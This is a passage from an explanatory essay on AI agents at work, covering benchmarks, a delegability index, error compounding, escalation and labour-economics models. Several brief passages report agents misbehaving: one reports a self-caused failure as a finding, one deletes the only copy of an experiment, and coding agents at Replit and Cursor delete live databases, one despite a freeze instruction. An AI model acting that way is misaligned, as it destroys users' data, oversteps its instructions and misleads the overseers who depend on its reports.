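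Agents are getting better at using computers, which should help both the agents that do the work and the AI judges that grade it. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a newer version of the computer-use benchmark on which Operator scored 38.1% in 2025. Astra took about 40 minutes per task in a simulation, while GPT-5.6 Sol took 75 minutes and scored 65.7%. The two versions of the benchmark differ, so these scores don't directly show how much agents have improved since Operator. No one has shown that a judge with better computer skills would have caught the RLI failures. Until someone does, absolute pass rates from AI judges on this kind of work deserve little trust.

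### Epoch AI's attempt to automate its own staff

A test built from other people's past projects can miss much of what an employer wants. In February 2026, Epoch AI researcher Anson Ho tried a more direct test by giving the best available agents tasks from his own job. The agents failed every task, though Ho predicted that this would change by the end of the decade.

Epoch expanded the experiment that autumn into a series called the Epoch Automation Reports. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that six models attempted 11 tasks from five areas of Epoch's work: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and the design of research projects. Each model had its own workspace and Google account and about as much background as a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task and could not ask a person for help.

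*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two top scorers, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the items on which Epoch would judge an employee's work. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand over the task.

Epoch would have rejected or sent back the work on every task if a person had submitted it, so the models were not two-thirds of the way to replacing the staff. Similarly, nobody can sign a bank reconciliation with only six or seven of its ten steps done correctly, and somebody has to find out which steps are wrong. The items that the models missed may also be the hard ones. For example, the models could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments that someone could run.

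In a pilot experiment on other AI models, GPT-6 Astra set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about what the models could do. This one mistake would have misled readers even if the rest of the analysis was excellent. Fable 5.1 failed a design task in a more ordinary way. It had many examples of Epoch's house style but still produced a chart too crowded to read easily, whereas a human designer made a simple one.

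The models generally did well at coding and data analysis, where the instructions were clear, and worse at tasks that required judgement or picking up a pattern from examples. Owen and Bye (2026) found a similar gap in research in another Epoch test, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* They asked agents to invent a new method for training AI models, and compared the results with those of a human method from a recent paper that the agents had not seen. The agents ran experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, but at best they achieved only 15% of the human method's improvement.

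Epoch now partly automates one task in its daily work, making basic charts, and has removed it from the test because Fable 5.1 produced an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time. Hong and colleagues expect more tasks to follow once models cross the threshold. This would help explain why AI's economic effects have lagged behind its test scores. When a score rises from 40% to 65%, somebody still has to check and repair the work, but a smaller improvement at the top of the scale can mean that a person no longer has to do the task.

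Removing the charts also affects how to read later results. If tasks are removed from the test once models master them, the average will stay below 100% even as Epoch automates more of its work. The list of removed tasks may eventually be more informative than the score.

New models did not change the result in November. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six, and none met Epoch's standard for employees. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were then the two highest-ranked models on Epoch's index of general AI capability. The test covers only one small employer, whose staff wrote the tasks and set the standard, so it provides little evidence about easier office work. Still, few other tests measure whether a particular employer would accept the work.

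### What METR's time horizon measures

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, instead measures an agent's *time horizon*, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the agent completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. An agent with a 50% time horizon of four hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that would take a skilled person four hours, even if the agent finishes them in ten minutes.

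METR times skilled people on a collection of tasks, mostly in software, which range from a few seconds to many hours. Each model attempts the tasks several times. METR then fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that gives the probability of success for a task of any length:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here *t* is the time the task takes a person, *h* is the model's time horizon and *β* describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the two logarithms cancel and the probability is one half. Because the formula uses logarithms, doubling a task from one hour to two makes as much difference as doubling it from eight to sixteen.

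A 50% success rate is convenient for statistics but is a low standard for an employee. The same curve also gives an 80% horizon, which is much shorter. If *β* is 0.6, for example, a model with a 50% horizon of ten hours has an 80% horizon of about two hours.

In its original study in March 2025, METR found that the 50% horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. It later estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Its first estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026, was about 14.5 hours, with an interval from 6 hours (less than a working day) to 98 hours (more than two working weeks).

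The method stops giving useful numbers beyond about 16 hours because METR has too few tasks that long. To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs some tasks that the model usually completes and some that it usually fails. When a model completes most of the longest tasks, the data show that its horizon is long but not how long, and one or two lucky or unlucky results can move the estimate by many hours. Adding longer tasks is slow and expensive because METR has to pay skilled people to spend days on each one. Opus 4.6 was already close to the limit, and the models of late 2026 are stronger.

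### Why longer projects were not harder on the RLI

The time horizon rests on the assumption that tasks that take people longer are harder for AI. The Center for AI Safety checked this on the RLI, using the professionals' working times, and found that the success rate was flat or rose slightly as projects got longer. It therefore decided against calculating a time horizon.

METR's result can still hold for software, because a longer programming task usually has more steps that depend on one another, and an early mistake can spoil everything that follows. But the RLI mixes very different kinds of work. An agent may be unable to transcribe music that a trained musician could transcribe quickly, yet take minutes to make a piece of digital art that would take a person hours. Across such different jobs, the time a person needs reflects how fiddly the work is for people and is a poor predictor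 of whether an agent can do it.

The pattern could even reverse when different fields are combined. In an invented example, an agent completes 5% of short audio projects and none of the long ones, and 40% of short coding projects but only 30% of the long ones. Longer work is harder in both fields. But if four-fifths of the short projects are audio and four-fifths of the long ones are coding, the agent completes 12% of all the short projects and 24% of all the long ones. With only 38 successes for the best agent, the RLI is too small to settle whether something like this happens within its 23 fields. Low scores also make any decline with project length hard to see, because a model that fails almost everything can't do much worse on long projects.

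The time horizon is best understood as a measure of how far agents have come in software and similar work. A horizon of 16 hours does not mean that an agent can do two days of anybody's work. OpenAI's tests of deep research support this caution, because a task's economic value predicted success better than its length did.

### GDPval and APEX-Agents

Two other benchmarks cover more conventional office work. GDPval, from OpenAI, has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in the nine industries that contribute most to US output. An agent might prepare a price quotation for a medical equipment customer or write a report on an insurance claim from investigators' notes. APEX-Agents, from the company Mercor, has 480 tasks in investment banking, management consulting and corporate law, such as deciding whether the data exposed in a breach count as personal data under European law. The table shows how they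 compared with the RLI when Brand and Burnham reviewed all three in February 2026.

| | GDPval | APEX-Agents | RLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin of the tasks | Written by experts | Written by experts and adjusted to be hard for models | Past freelance projects |
| Average human time | 7 hours | 2 hours | 29 hours |
| Information supplied | Only what is needed | Much more than is needed | Only what is needed |
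| Judge | Human experts compare AI and human work | An AI checks the answer against a list of facts | Human experts compare AI and human work |
| Best score, February 2026 | 74% | 30% | 4% |

These scores are ten months old, and developers have released much stronger models since, so the figures for GDPval and APEX-Agents are useful mainly for comparing the tests. Scores varied widely between tests, even for models of the same generation. On GDPval, experts preferred GPT-5.2 Pro's work on 60% of tasks and called a tie on another 14%, which together give its 74% score. In the same month, no agent had completed more than about 5% of RLI projects.

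Agents did far worse on APEX-Agents' two-hour tasks than on GDPval's seven-hour ones, so human working time again doesn't explain the order. One reason is that the APEX-Agents task writers deliberately made the tasks difficult for models. Another is probably that agents have to find the relevant documents among duplicates, half-finished work and files about other clients, whereas GDPval tasks either include the necessary material or require agents to find it on the web. Language models are also good at the research and writing that make up most of GDPval, but not at producing the video, audio and 3D models required in the RLI.

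The benchmarks also differ in how they grade answers. APEX-Agents can reasonably use an AI judge because most of its answers are short texts and the judge only has to confirm particular facts, which is much easier than deciding whether a client would accept an animation. But even on GDPval, OpenAI found that its automated grader agreed with human experts about five percentage points less often than the experts agreed with one another, and said the grader could not fully replace them.

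Brand and Burnham's main criticism, which applies to all three tests, is that the agent gets one fixed set of instructions, works alone and hands in one result. An employee normally asks what the request means, learns halfway through that somebody wants something else, and has to remember the firm's policies and last month's decisions. Test designers also remove confidential details from the files, which may make the data simpler. A test version of the March reconciliation would provide a folder with exactly the right statement, ledger and invoices, and the agent would not need to ask the sales department about an odd payment.

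For this reason, Brand and Burnham argue that even perfect scores would not show that agents could automate a profession from end to end. They would expect workers to spend less time producing things and more time planning, delegating and checking, much as programmers have begun to do, which would still be a substantial change. A low score is still a bad sign, because an agent that fails with perfect instructions is unlikely to do better with vague ones.

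Researchers also disagree about which work to test. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) criticise GDPval for choosing fields by their share of the economy. They argue that the best models are too expensive for many tasks and that a benchmark should concentrate on the fields where these models matter most. Their test, released in November 2026, has 206 tasks in areas such as chip design, law, finance and cybersecurity, and leaves out government and real estate. This is a sensible way to track the most advanced models, but it is less useful for estimating how much paid work agents can do, because the tasks don't represent the work most people do.

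### Simulated workdays

Some newer tests are designed to include the messy conditions that earlier ones removed. ORGWorld gives agents simulated nine-hour workdays in which their responsibilities change and they have to follow the organisation's rules without constant direction. According to EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of the workdays and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4%. Thirteen of the 18 models tested completed fewer than 20%.

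Fable 5.2's result is impressive on a test designed to answer the complaint that earlier tasks were too self-contained. It suggests that changing instructions are no longer an insurmountable problem for the best agents, though a simulated organisation is still simpler than a real one, and the same model did not meet Epoch's standard for its employees. Models differ so much that a firm may rightly find a cheaper or older agent useless but wrongly assume the same of the best one. A firm that has read about the best agent may also be disappointed by the one it can afford. Even when an agent completes seven workdays in ten, someone has to find and fix the failures in the other three.

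## What stops an agent from taking over a whole job?

Benchmarks show which separate tasks an agent can finish. A worker also has to connect those tasks, deal with problems that arise between them and answer for the result. An agent could therefore do most of a job's tasks and still be unable to replace the worker. One obstacle is that agents can seldom finish a task without any human step. Their errors also build up over long sequences of steps, and much of what a worker does never appears in a list of tasks.

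### The Agent Delegability Index

In October 2026, Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño published the Agent Delegability Index, an estimate of how much of the world's work agents could take over. It applies their four-level scale of delegation to 18,796 task statements from O*NET, a US database that describes what people do in 923 occupations.

Two of Anthropic's models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, rated every task. Their instructions described the agents available in October 2026, which can browse the web, run code and operate a computer but have no body. The models disagreed on about a third of the tasks, and for those the researchers used the lower rating.

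People checked only a small part of the models' ratings. A group led by Jiménez Londoño rated 300 tasks without seeing the models' answers and matched their consensus level on 71%. The researchers had planned to have three independent people rate 1,500 tasks, but decided against it to save time and money. Instead, a third Anthropic model with web search rated the 1,500 tasks and matched the consensus on 81%.

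The researchers weighted each task by its importance and frequency within its occupation. They then weighted each occupation by its number of workers in 146 countries, which together have 2.3 billion workers. By this measure, 35.2% of task time is at least partly delegable and only 2.5% is fully delegable. "Task time" is a loose term here because the weights reflect importance and frequency rather than hours. The models also estimated how much of the time spent on each task an agent could take over, which gives a lower figure of 29.5%.

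The large gap between partial and full delegation also appears within occupations. The models rated every task of accounting associate professionals, a group that includes bookkeepers, as at least partly delegable and 35.5% as fully delegable, a high share for this index. Managers had the most work that was at least partly delegable, 81.8%, but an agent could finish very little of it alone.

Full delegation is most likely for tasks that take a person about 12 minutes. Shorter tasks are often brief parts of physical or personal work, while longer ones usually include some step that needs a person. Agents can now work for many hours on software, so the pattern does not reflect a limit on how long they can run. The task durations are rough estimates generated by the models themselves.

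The share of work that can be delegated is higher in richer countries. It is 48.7% in high-income countries and 22.5% in low-income ones, with Singapore at 64.2% and Burundi at 14.7%. Almost all of the difference comes from the mix of occupations, because poorer countries employ more people in farming, crafts and manual labour. The index uses the same American task descriptions everywhere, so an accountant in Burundi who worked on paper would get the same score as one in Singapore.

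### Four barriers to full delegation

The models also recorded which of four barriers applied to each task. A task can have several barriers, and the record doesn't prove which one is the reason a person still does it.

The simplest barrier is *physical*. A stonemason has to cut and place stone, and the models identified no work in the occupation that an agent could even partly take over. This barrier applies to about 90% of the work in agriculture and 94% in elementary occupations such as labouring.

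*Accountability* is a barrier when a law, a licence or professional liability requires a human to perform or sign the work, as with the radiologist's report. It affects 45% of professionals' work but only 11% of clerical work, which helps explain why clerks have by far the most tasks that can be fully delegated.

*Trust* covers work that depends on care, persuasion or confidence in a person who is present. A manager could have an agent draft a plan for redundancies, but would still have to talk to the staff. The models' results show this barrier in about half of managers' work.

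*Access* is the most common barrier in offices, where it applies to 64% to 74% of the work, depending on the occupational group. A bookkeeper can log in to the bank's portal or ask a colleague for a missing invoice, but an agent may be unable to do either. Access is also the easiest barrier for an employer to remove.

### How far to trust the index

The main weakness of the index is that it relies on models to judge what models can do. Haiku's ratings alone would have put the world figure at 51.4%, and Sonnet's alone at 35.3%. When the instructions described Sonnet as a coding agent with tools, the share of the 1,500 tasks that it rated at least partly delegable rose from 38% to 57%. The researchers had good reason to prefer the neutral wording, since it produced ratings closer to the human ones, but such a large shift means that 35.2% is a rough estimate.

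The 2.5% figure may be too low. The human raters rated 50 of their 300 tasks as full delegation, but the models rated 42 of those 50 as partial delegation. Even by the human ratings, five in six tasks needed a person for at least part of the work.

The index also adds little to older rankings of occupations. Its scores correlate at r = 0.93 with the exposure scores of Eloundou and colleagues, where 1 would be a perfect match. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño had said in advance that a correlation above 0.80 would mean their index added little beyond exposure. The occupations that agents could take over are mostly the ones that chatbots could already speed up. The new parts of the index are the split between partial and full delegation and the record of barriers, and both depend heavily on the models' judgement.

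### Ten steps at 95%

Even if an agent can do every task in a sequence, it may not get through the whole sequence. The Georgia guide divides a bank reconciliation into ten steps. Suppose that an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, and that success at one step has no effect on the others. The chance of getting all ten right is then

P(all ten correct) = p¹⁰

If errors are independent and go uncorrected, an agent that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete a ten-step task correctly about 60% of the time. At 99% per step, this rises to about 90%, and the agent needs 99.9% per step to reach 99% overall. A job also involves repeating tasks. If a monthly reconciliation takes ten steps, an agent that is 99% reliable at each step would get all twelve of a year's reconciliations right only about 30% of the time.

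But the steps in a real task aren't independent. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,518 agent runs in software engineering, computer use and science, in which human annotators had marked the first mistake. A wrong step made the next one 11 to 14 times more likely to be wrong. After the first mistake, agents completed the task in only 30.5% of runs, and in 38.5% they never noticed the error.

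*Beyond pass@1* (2026) argues that correlated errors make long tasks exponentially less reliable than the independent model predicts, but this is true only if early mistakes raise the overall error rate. If each step still fails 5% of the time on average and the failures cluster, more runs will be free of errors than the independent model predicts, and the runs with errors will contain more of them.

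An agent is more likely to finish a job if it can recover from its mistakes. Suppose it has a 95% chance of getting each step right, provided all the earlier steps were right. About 60% of ten-step runs will then contain no mistakes. If the agent rescues 30.5% of the others, as in the runs that Rahman and colleagues studied, its overall success rate rises to about 72%. The rate of recovery depends on the feedback the agent gets. Agents working on software often missed their own mistakes but recovered because the environment exposed the errors, for example through a failed test. Agents that operated computers were more likely to notice an error but got stuck.

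Checks can help even more. If a check catches and fixes four out of five errors at every step, the reliability of each step rises from 95% to 99%, and the success rate over ten steps rises from 60% to 90%. But errors are hard to find. Rahman and colleagues tested six leading models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, on finding the first mistake in software and computer-use runs, and none found it in more than a third of the runs. A small model trained for this purpose did better. Using it to choose the best of several attempts at each task raised the success rate on a test of command-line work from 81.8% to 90.2%.

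### Why adjacent steps matter

If a person has to check every step, delegation may save little time. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) analyses what happens when the AI runs several steps in a row and a person checks only the last. In one example, a data scientist defines a business question, finds the data, builds an analysis, drafts a report and presents it. The AI could do the three middle steps as one chain, and the data scientist would check only the report.

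In their model, the AI repeats the whole chain until the result passes the check. The expected human time is

time for the chain = t / (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ)

where *t* is the time needed to check the final output once and each *q* is the AI's chance of getting that step right.

In one of their numerical examples, three steps take a person 25, 6 and 8 minutes (the units are added here), and the AI succeeds at them 95%, 30% and 90% of the time. Taken separately, only the third step is worth giving to the AI, because checking its work on the first would take as long as doing it, and it fails too often on the second. Dividing the work this way takes 35.4 minutes of human time. If the AI runs all three steps and a person spends four minutes checking each final result, the expected human time is 4 / (0.95 × 0.30 × 0.90), or 15.6 minutes. The AI needs about four attempts on average, but checking them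 all still takes less time than having a person do the first two steps.

The order of the steps matters as well as their number. In one example, a workflow has two steps that are fairly easy for AI and two that are hard. If the easy and hard steps alternate, the firm does best to use no AI, but if the easy steps are next to each other, it does best to have AI do both of them.

Real-world evidence supports the same conclusion, but more weakly. Demirer and colleagues combined O*NET's task lists with data on what people use Claude for. Tasks done with AI sat next to each other more often than chance would produce, but runs of these tasks averaged only 1.45 tasks. A task was 4 to 6 percentage points more likely to be done with AI if its immediate neighbour was, after allowing for differences between types of work. In a separate set of documented business processes, AI did less where the steps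 suited to it were scattered. The researchers could not detect this pattern in the O*NET data, for which a language model had to supply the order of the tasks. All of these findings are correlations, and the usage data come from chatbot conversations, so they are only indirect evidence about agents.

The model also assumes that the final check reveals any earlier error and that a failed attempt does no harm, but neither is always true. Rahman and colleagues describe a run in which an agent ran out of disk space, deleted a large folder that held the only copy of a long experiment, and then finished its task and passed the test.

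### What a list of tasks leaves out

Garicano, Li and Wu (2026), in *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle*, point out that employers pay for jobs, which are bundles of tasks. In a weak bundle, a firm can cheaply separate one task and give it to a machine. In a strong bundle, tasks are so costly to separate that AI improves the person's work without replacing the person. According to Princeton's summary of a talk on this research, tasks stay bundled when they must be closely timed, when one provides knowledge useful for another, or when an employer can measure only their joint result. The summary gives the example of radiologists, who also talk to patients, consult surgeons and decide hard cases.

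Much of that knowledge is context that nobody has written down. A bookkeeper who has spent the month chasing late invoices knows that one customer is disputing a bill, and so understands an odd payment at once. If an agent takes over the reconciliation, somebody has to tell it about the dispute. *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* similarly concludes, on theoretical grounds, that automation splits a job when the machine has standardised connections to the rest of the work, but can widen the job when running the machine requires the worker's context.

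*Exceptions* are a second problem. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) found that 16 of 20 deployed agent systems followed task sequences that developers had largely fixed in advance. This works well for routine cases and leaves the unusual ones to people. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that handled standard customer chats under staff supervision at Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company, in August 2024. Fewer than 10% of all chats were standard enough for the agent, and of those it handled, it resolved only 35% without passing them to a person. Agents have improved greatly since then, so the figures are more useful as an example of how a firm divides such work than as a measure of current agents.

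Splitting a job also requires coordination, because whoever does one task has to explain it to whoever does the next. Demirer and colleagues include the effort of these hand-offs in their theory, and AI might reduce it by summarising what has been done. But AI also changes the skills each task requires, so the theory does not predict whether jobs will become broader or narrower. There is little direct evidence on this question, according to *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (2026).

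Finally, someone has to answer for mistakes. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) lists two cases in which coding agents deleted companies' live databases. Replit's agent did so despite an explicit instruction to freeze changes. Another agent, running in the coding tool Cursor, deleted the database and its backups in about nine seconds, too fast for anyone to stop it. An agent cannot pay damages or lose a licence, so the firm or a person in it has to bear the consequences.

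These duties last as long as the job does. Zhu and Cai found much stronger evidence that agents can complete bounded tasks than that they can manage obligations over weeks or months.

### Why agents hand work back

For these reasons, agents often stop and ask a person to take over, which developers call escalation. Under a typical rule from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), an agent should escalate if its estimated chance of success is too low, the action is irreversible, or the cost exceeds its budget. In the survey for *Measuring Agents in Production*, 68% of deployed agents took fewer than ten steps before a person had to intervene. Developers often set these limits because they did not trust the agents to go further. The survey is a year old, and coding agents in particular now run for much longer.

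The table applies the usual reasons for escalation, most of them from Zhu and Cai, to the accounts department. The examples and most of the remedies are illustrations.

| Why the agent stops | Example | What would remove the obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Missing information | A customer's payment matches no invoice | Access to emails, contracts and past decisions |
| Approval | A correcting entry is ready to post | Actions that are easy to undo, spending limits and automatic checks |
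| Credentials | The bank's portal asks for the controller's login | A separate account for the agent, with narrow permissions that expire |
| Judgement | Two company policies conflict over how to record a refund | Clearer rules and a record of earlier rulings |
| Physical act | An uncashed cheque is in a drawer | Electronic payments, or a person or robot to fetch it |
| Responsibility | Someone has to sign the accounts | New laws or contracts that settle who is liable |

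Software companies have gone furthest in removing approvals. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a program that checks each action replaced most permission requests on several of the company's plans in August 2026. The program aims to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's own environment. Cursor reports that its similar system interrupts the user in only about 7% of chats. That figure doesn't show how many harmful actions the system misses. Human approval is an imperfect safeguard too. Zhu and Cai warn that people who see too many requests may approve them without thinking.

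Missing information and judgement are harder to deal with. Anthropic's data, reported in Darwin's *How much freedom do we give AI agents*, show that Claude Code most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), while 13% of stops were to clarify a vague request. A more capable model would guess better, but it can't look up a preference that the user hasn't yet formed. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) distinguishes gaps that an agent can fill from existing records from those that only the person delegating the work can fill. It treats human attention as the scarce resource, because each question from one agent leaves that person less time for the other agents.

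An agent that asks for help too late can do more harm than one that asks too often. In the Alibaba experiment, when staff took over because a problem was beyond the agent's abilities, customer ratings were about the same as in similar chats that staff had handled from the start, though the chats took 19% longer. When the system handed over a customer who was already frustrated, the chat took 41% longer and the rating fell by 0.93 points on a five-point scale. Staff also made less effort in these chats, perhaps because they thought it was too late to satisfy the customer. Wang and colleagues found that ratings fell less when staff stepped in on their own initiative, which they usually did earlier.

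Better models will not by themselves remove the need for someone to take responsibility. Even if an agent writes every radiology report, the radiologist still needs enough time with the images to justify signing. Tomašev and colleagues ask how many agents one person can supervise without tiring or missing too many errors. They expect the number to vary with the task and to be lower where mistakes are more serious.

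## What does economic theory predict when AI does the work instead of helping with it?

An agent that needs supervision can still reduce the demand for workers if one person can supervise work that used to take several. Whether it does depends mainly on how much more of the work customers buy once it is cheaper, and on whether new work appears for people to do. Economists have useful models of both factors, which show that an assistant and an agent can have opposite effects on the same worker. The models do not establish how large the effects will be, and forecasts of future employment differ enormously.

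### Displacement, productivity and new tasks

Much of the debate uses a task-based model. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, treat production as a set of tasks, each of which a firm gives either to workers or to machines. Automation moves a task from workers to machines. The *displacement effect* is that workers earn a smaller share of the value of what the firm produces. The *productivity effect* is that cheaper production lets firms produce more, which raises demand for workers in the remaining tasks. Firms may also create new tasks that people do better than machines. In their model, this *reinstatement effect* always raises both labour's share and the demand for labour.

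A simple identity shows how the effects combine:

total pay = value of output × labour's share

Suppose an industry produces $100 million of output, and automation cuts workers' share of it from 60% to 50%. Output would have to rise by 20%, to $120 million, to keep total pay at $60 million. If output rises by only 10%, total pay falls to $55 million. If new tasks then raise workers' share to 55%, total pay recovers to $60.5 million. Without new tasks, the demand for labour falls whenever output rises too little to offset the drop in workers' share.

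The theory implies that mediocre machines can be worse for workers than excellent ones, because the productivity effect depends on how much money the machine saves. If the machine is only slightly cheaper than the worker, the worker still loses the task but output hardly grows. Acemoglu and Restrepo call such technologies "so-so". In *The AI Labor Debate*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Tawil (2026) gives the typical example of a shop that replaces four cashiers with four self-checkout kiosks and one employee to watch them. Output per worker rises fourfold, but customers don't buy more groceries as a result.

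In this model, an assistant mostly has a productivity effect, because the worker keeps the task. An agent also has a displacement effect, because it takes over the task. It creates a few new tasks too, such as writing its instructions and checking its work, but these may not go to the people who used to do the job, and they may take far fewer hours.

New tasks have not always kept pace with automation. When Acemoglu and Restrepo applied their model to industry data, they found that employment had grown more slowly over the previous three decades because displacement sped up while reinstatement and productivity growth weakened. Their data end before generative AI.

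### Co-workers and co-pilots

The task-based model treats workers as a fairly uniform group. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, Ide and Talamàs (2023) ask which workers gain and which lose. Their distinction between "co-pilots" and "co-workers" closely matches the one between assistants and agents.

In their model, people differ only in how much they know, on a scale from 0 to 1. Each piece of work involves a problem of unknown difficulty. A person with knowledge of 0.6 can solve 60% of problems alone. Someone who gets stuck can ask an expert, but each question takes up some of the expert's time. Firms therefore organise themselves so that less knowledgeable people do the routine work and more knowledgeable people deal with the exceptions. The number of workers that one expert can support is

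n = 1 / (h × (1 − z))

where *z* is the workers' knowledge and *h* is the time each question takes, as a fraction of the time needed for a whole piece of work. If *h* is one half, an expert can support four workers who solve half of their problems alone, or ten who solve 80%.

Ide and Talamàs then add AI, which turns computing power into any number of agents with the same level of knowledge. They assume computing power is plentiful compared with human time. An AI co-worker can do anything a person with that knowledge can do, including taking on work by itself. An AI co-pilot can only give advice, because of technical limits or regulation.

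The table applies their wage formulas to their illustrative values, with knowledge spread evenly across the population and *h* equal to one half. The basic AI can solve 42.5% of problems and the advanced AI 85%. An income of 1 equals the value of one successfully completed piece of work.

| | Least knowledgeable person | Most knowledgeable person | Average person |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.36 | 1.58 | 0.69 |
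| Basic co-pilot | 0.43 | 1.56 | 0.70 |
| Basic co-worker | 0.27 | 2.00 | 0.76 |
| Advanced co-pilot | 0.85 | 1.24 | 0.87 |
| Advanced co-worker | 0.43 | 2.00 | 0.71 |

AI co-pilots help the least knowledgeable people most, because they give cheap advice and do not compete for routine work. They can hurt experts, who used to earn money by giving that advice. AI co-workers benefit experts, who can hand routine work to as many agents as they can supervise. A basic co-worker hurts the least knowledgeable people because it competes with them and draws the best experts away to supervise AI, which leaves less knowledgeable people to help the human workers. If the co-worker is advanced enough, its usefulness as an adviser outweighs these effects, and the least knowledgeable people gain as well. People who know about as much as the AI always lose. In the example, such a person's income falls from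 0.58 to 0.43 when the basic co-worker is introduced.

Total output is always higher when AI is a co-worker than when it is a co-pilot, because computing power not needed for advice can do productive work instead of sitting idle. Ide and Talamàs therefore see a trade-off between output and equality when governments regulate how autonomously AI may act. The table also shows that the average person earns 0.87 with an advanced AI co-pilot but only 0.71 with an advanced AI co-worker, even though the economy produces more with the co-worker. The difference goes to whoever owns the computing power. How much this matters depends on how widely people share that ownership, which the model does not specify.

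This is a good reason not to extrapolate from the early experiments on assistants. In customer support and professional writing, the weakest workers gained most, as the model predicts for co-pilots. Ide and Talamàs warn that the pattern may not hold for AI that works alone. They cite a fall in job advertisements for entry-level office work after the launch of ChatGPT as a sign that firms already treated AI partly as a basic co-worker. They add that the same system may count as basic in a rich country and advanced in a poorer one, because the effect depends on what the local workforce knows.

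The model's predictions depend on two assumptions. The first is that there is always more work than people and machines can do, so nobody is unemployed. When Ide and Talamàs instead let computing power outgrow the available work, everyone who knows less than the AI loses their job. The second is that an agent recognises when it can't solve a problem and asks for help. Rahman and colleagues found that real agents often miss their own mistakes. An expert who has to look for hidden errors can supervise fewer agents than the formula implies, so experts probably gain less from today's agents than the model predicts.

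### Which tasks the machine takes

A job usually mixes easy and difficult tasks, and it matters which ones the machine takes over. *Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025) starts with accounting clerks and inventory clerks, who in 1980 both spent much of their time on routine work that software could do. Accounting clerks no longer had to do tasks such as reconciling bank statements, which left them mostly with harder work such as solving problems and making decisions. For inventory clerks, the routine record-keeping was the skilled part of the job, and without it they were largely left counting, weighing and stocking.

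Autor and Thompson's theory is that expertise raises pay but also keeps people out of an occupation. If a machine takes the easy tasks, the job becomes more specialised, so pay rises but fewer people qualify. If it takes the expert tasks, more people can do the job and pay falls. The American figures for both occupations fit the theory:

| | Workers, 1980 | Workers, 2018 | Hourly pay, 1980 | Hourly pay, 2018 |
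|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeepers and accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Stock and inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

The pay figures are adjusted for inflation. Autor and Thompson found the same pattern across 303 occupations. They compared official task descriptions from 1977 and 2018 to see which tasks had disappeared, and estimated how much expertise each task needed by how rare and specialised its vocabulary was. In an MIT Sloan article, Thompson gives the example of taxi drivers. Satellite navigation replaced their knowledge of the streets, so pay fell and many more people became drivers.

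Measures of exposure don't distinguish between losing expert tasks and losing easy ones. In an example from MIT Economics lecture slides (2026), an occupation loses 25% of its tasks. Productivity rises in either case, but losing the expert tasks raises employment while pay stagnates or falls, and losing the easy tasks raises pay while employment stagnates or falls.

An agent that takes over reconciliations would continue the trend since 1980 towards fewer, better-paid bookkeepers who deal with disputes and odd payments. An agent that can also settle the disputes would tend to have the opposite effect, leading to more bookkeepers on lower pay. Language models are often strong at tasks that used to require long training, such as legal research or programming, so some professions may follow the pattern of taxi drivers rather than that of accounting clerks.

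Autor and Thompson acknowledge that the number of accounting clerks may have fallen because people wanted only so much accounting, rather than because too few people were qualified. Their model rules this out by assuming that demand responds strongly to price. It also assumes that people in the occupation must still do whatever the machine does not. If an agent can do the whole job, the employer no longer needs to pay for human expertise.

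### When delegation saves time

None of this happens unless delegating is worthwhile for the person doing it. Suppose that a task takes 60 minutes by hand and 40 minutes with an assistant. An agent needs 10 minutes of the person's time for instructions and checking. If its work fails the check, the person redoes the task by hand. The expected human time is

expected time = c + (1 − p) × 60

where *c* is the time for instructions and checking and *p* is the agent's chance of success. With a 70% success rate, this is 10 + 0.3 × 60 = 28 minutes, which is 12 minutes less than with the assistant. Delegation is better than assistance whenever

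p > (20 + c) / 60

so with 10 minutes of instructions and checking the agent only has to succeed more than half the time.

The result is sensitive to checking time. If instructions and checking take 25 minutes, the agent has to succeed more than 75% of the time to beat the assistant. An agent with a 70% success rate would now take 43 minutes of the person's time on average, so the assistant would be better. If instructions and checking take 40 minutes, even a perfect agent saves no time over the assistant. A firm can therefore gain as much from making work easier to check as from buying a better agent. In this example, cutting 15 minutes from the check saves as much time as raising the success rate by 25 percentage points.

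A sensible worker might redo failed work with the assistant instead of by hand. The expected time then falls to 22 minutes, and with the shorter check the agent only has to succeed more than 25% of the time. This may be one reason unreliable agents became popular with programmers, who could easily see whether the code ran and already had good assistants to fall back on.

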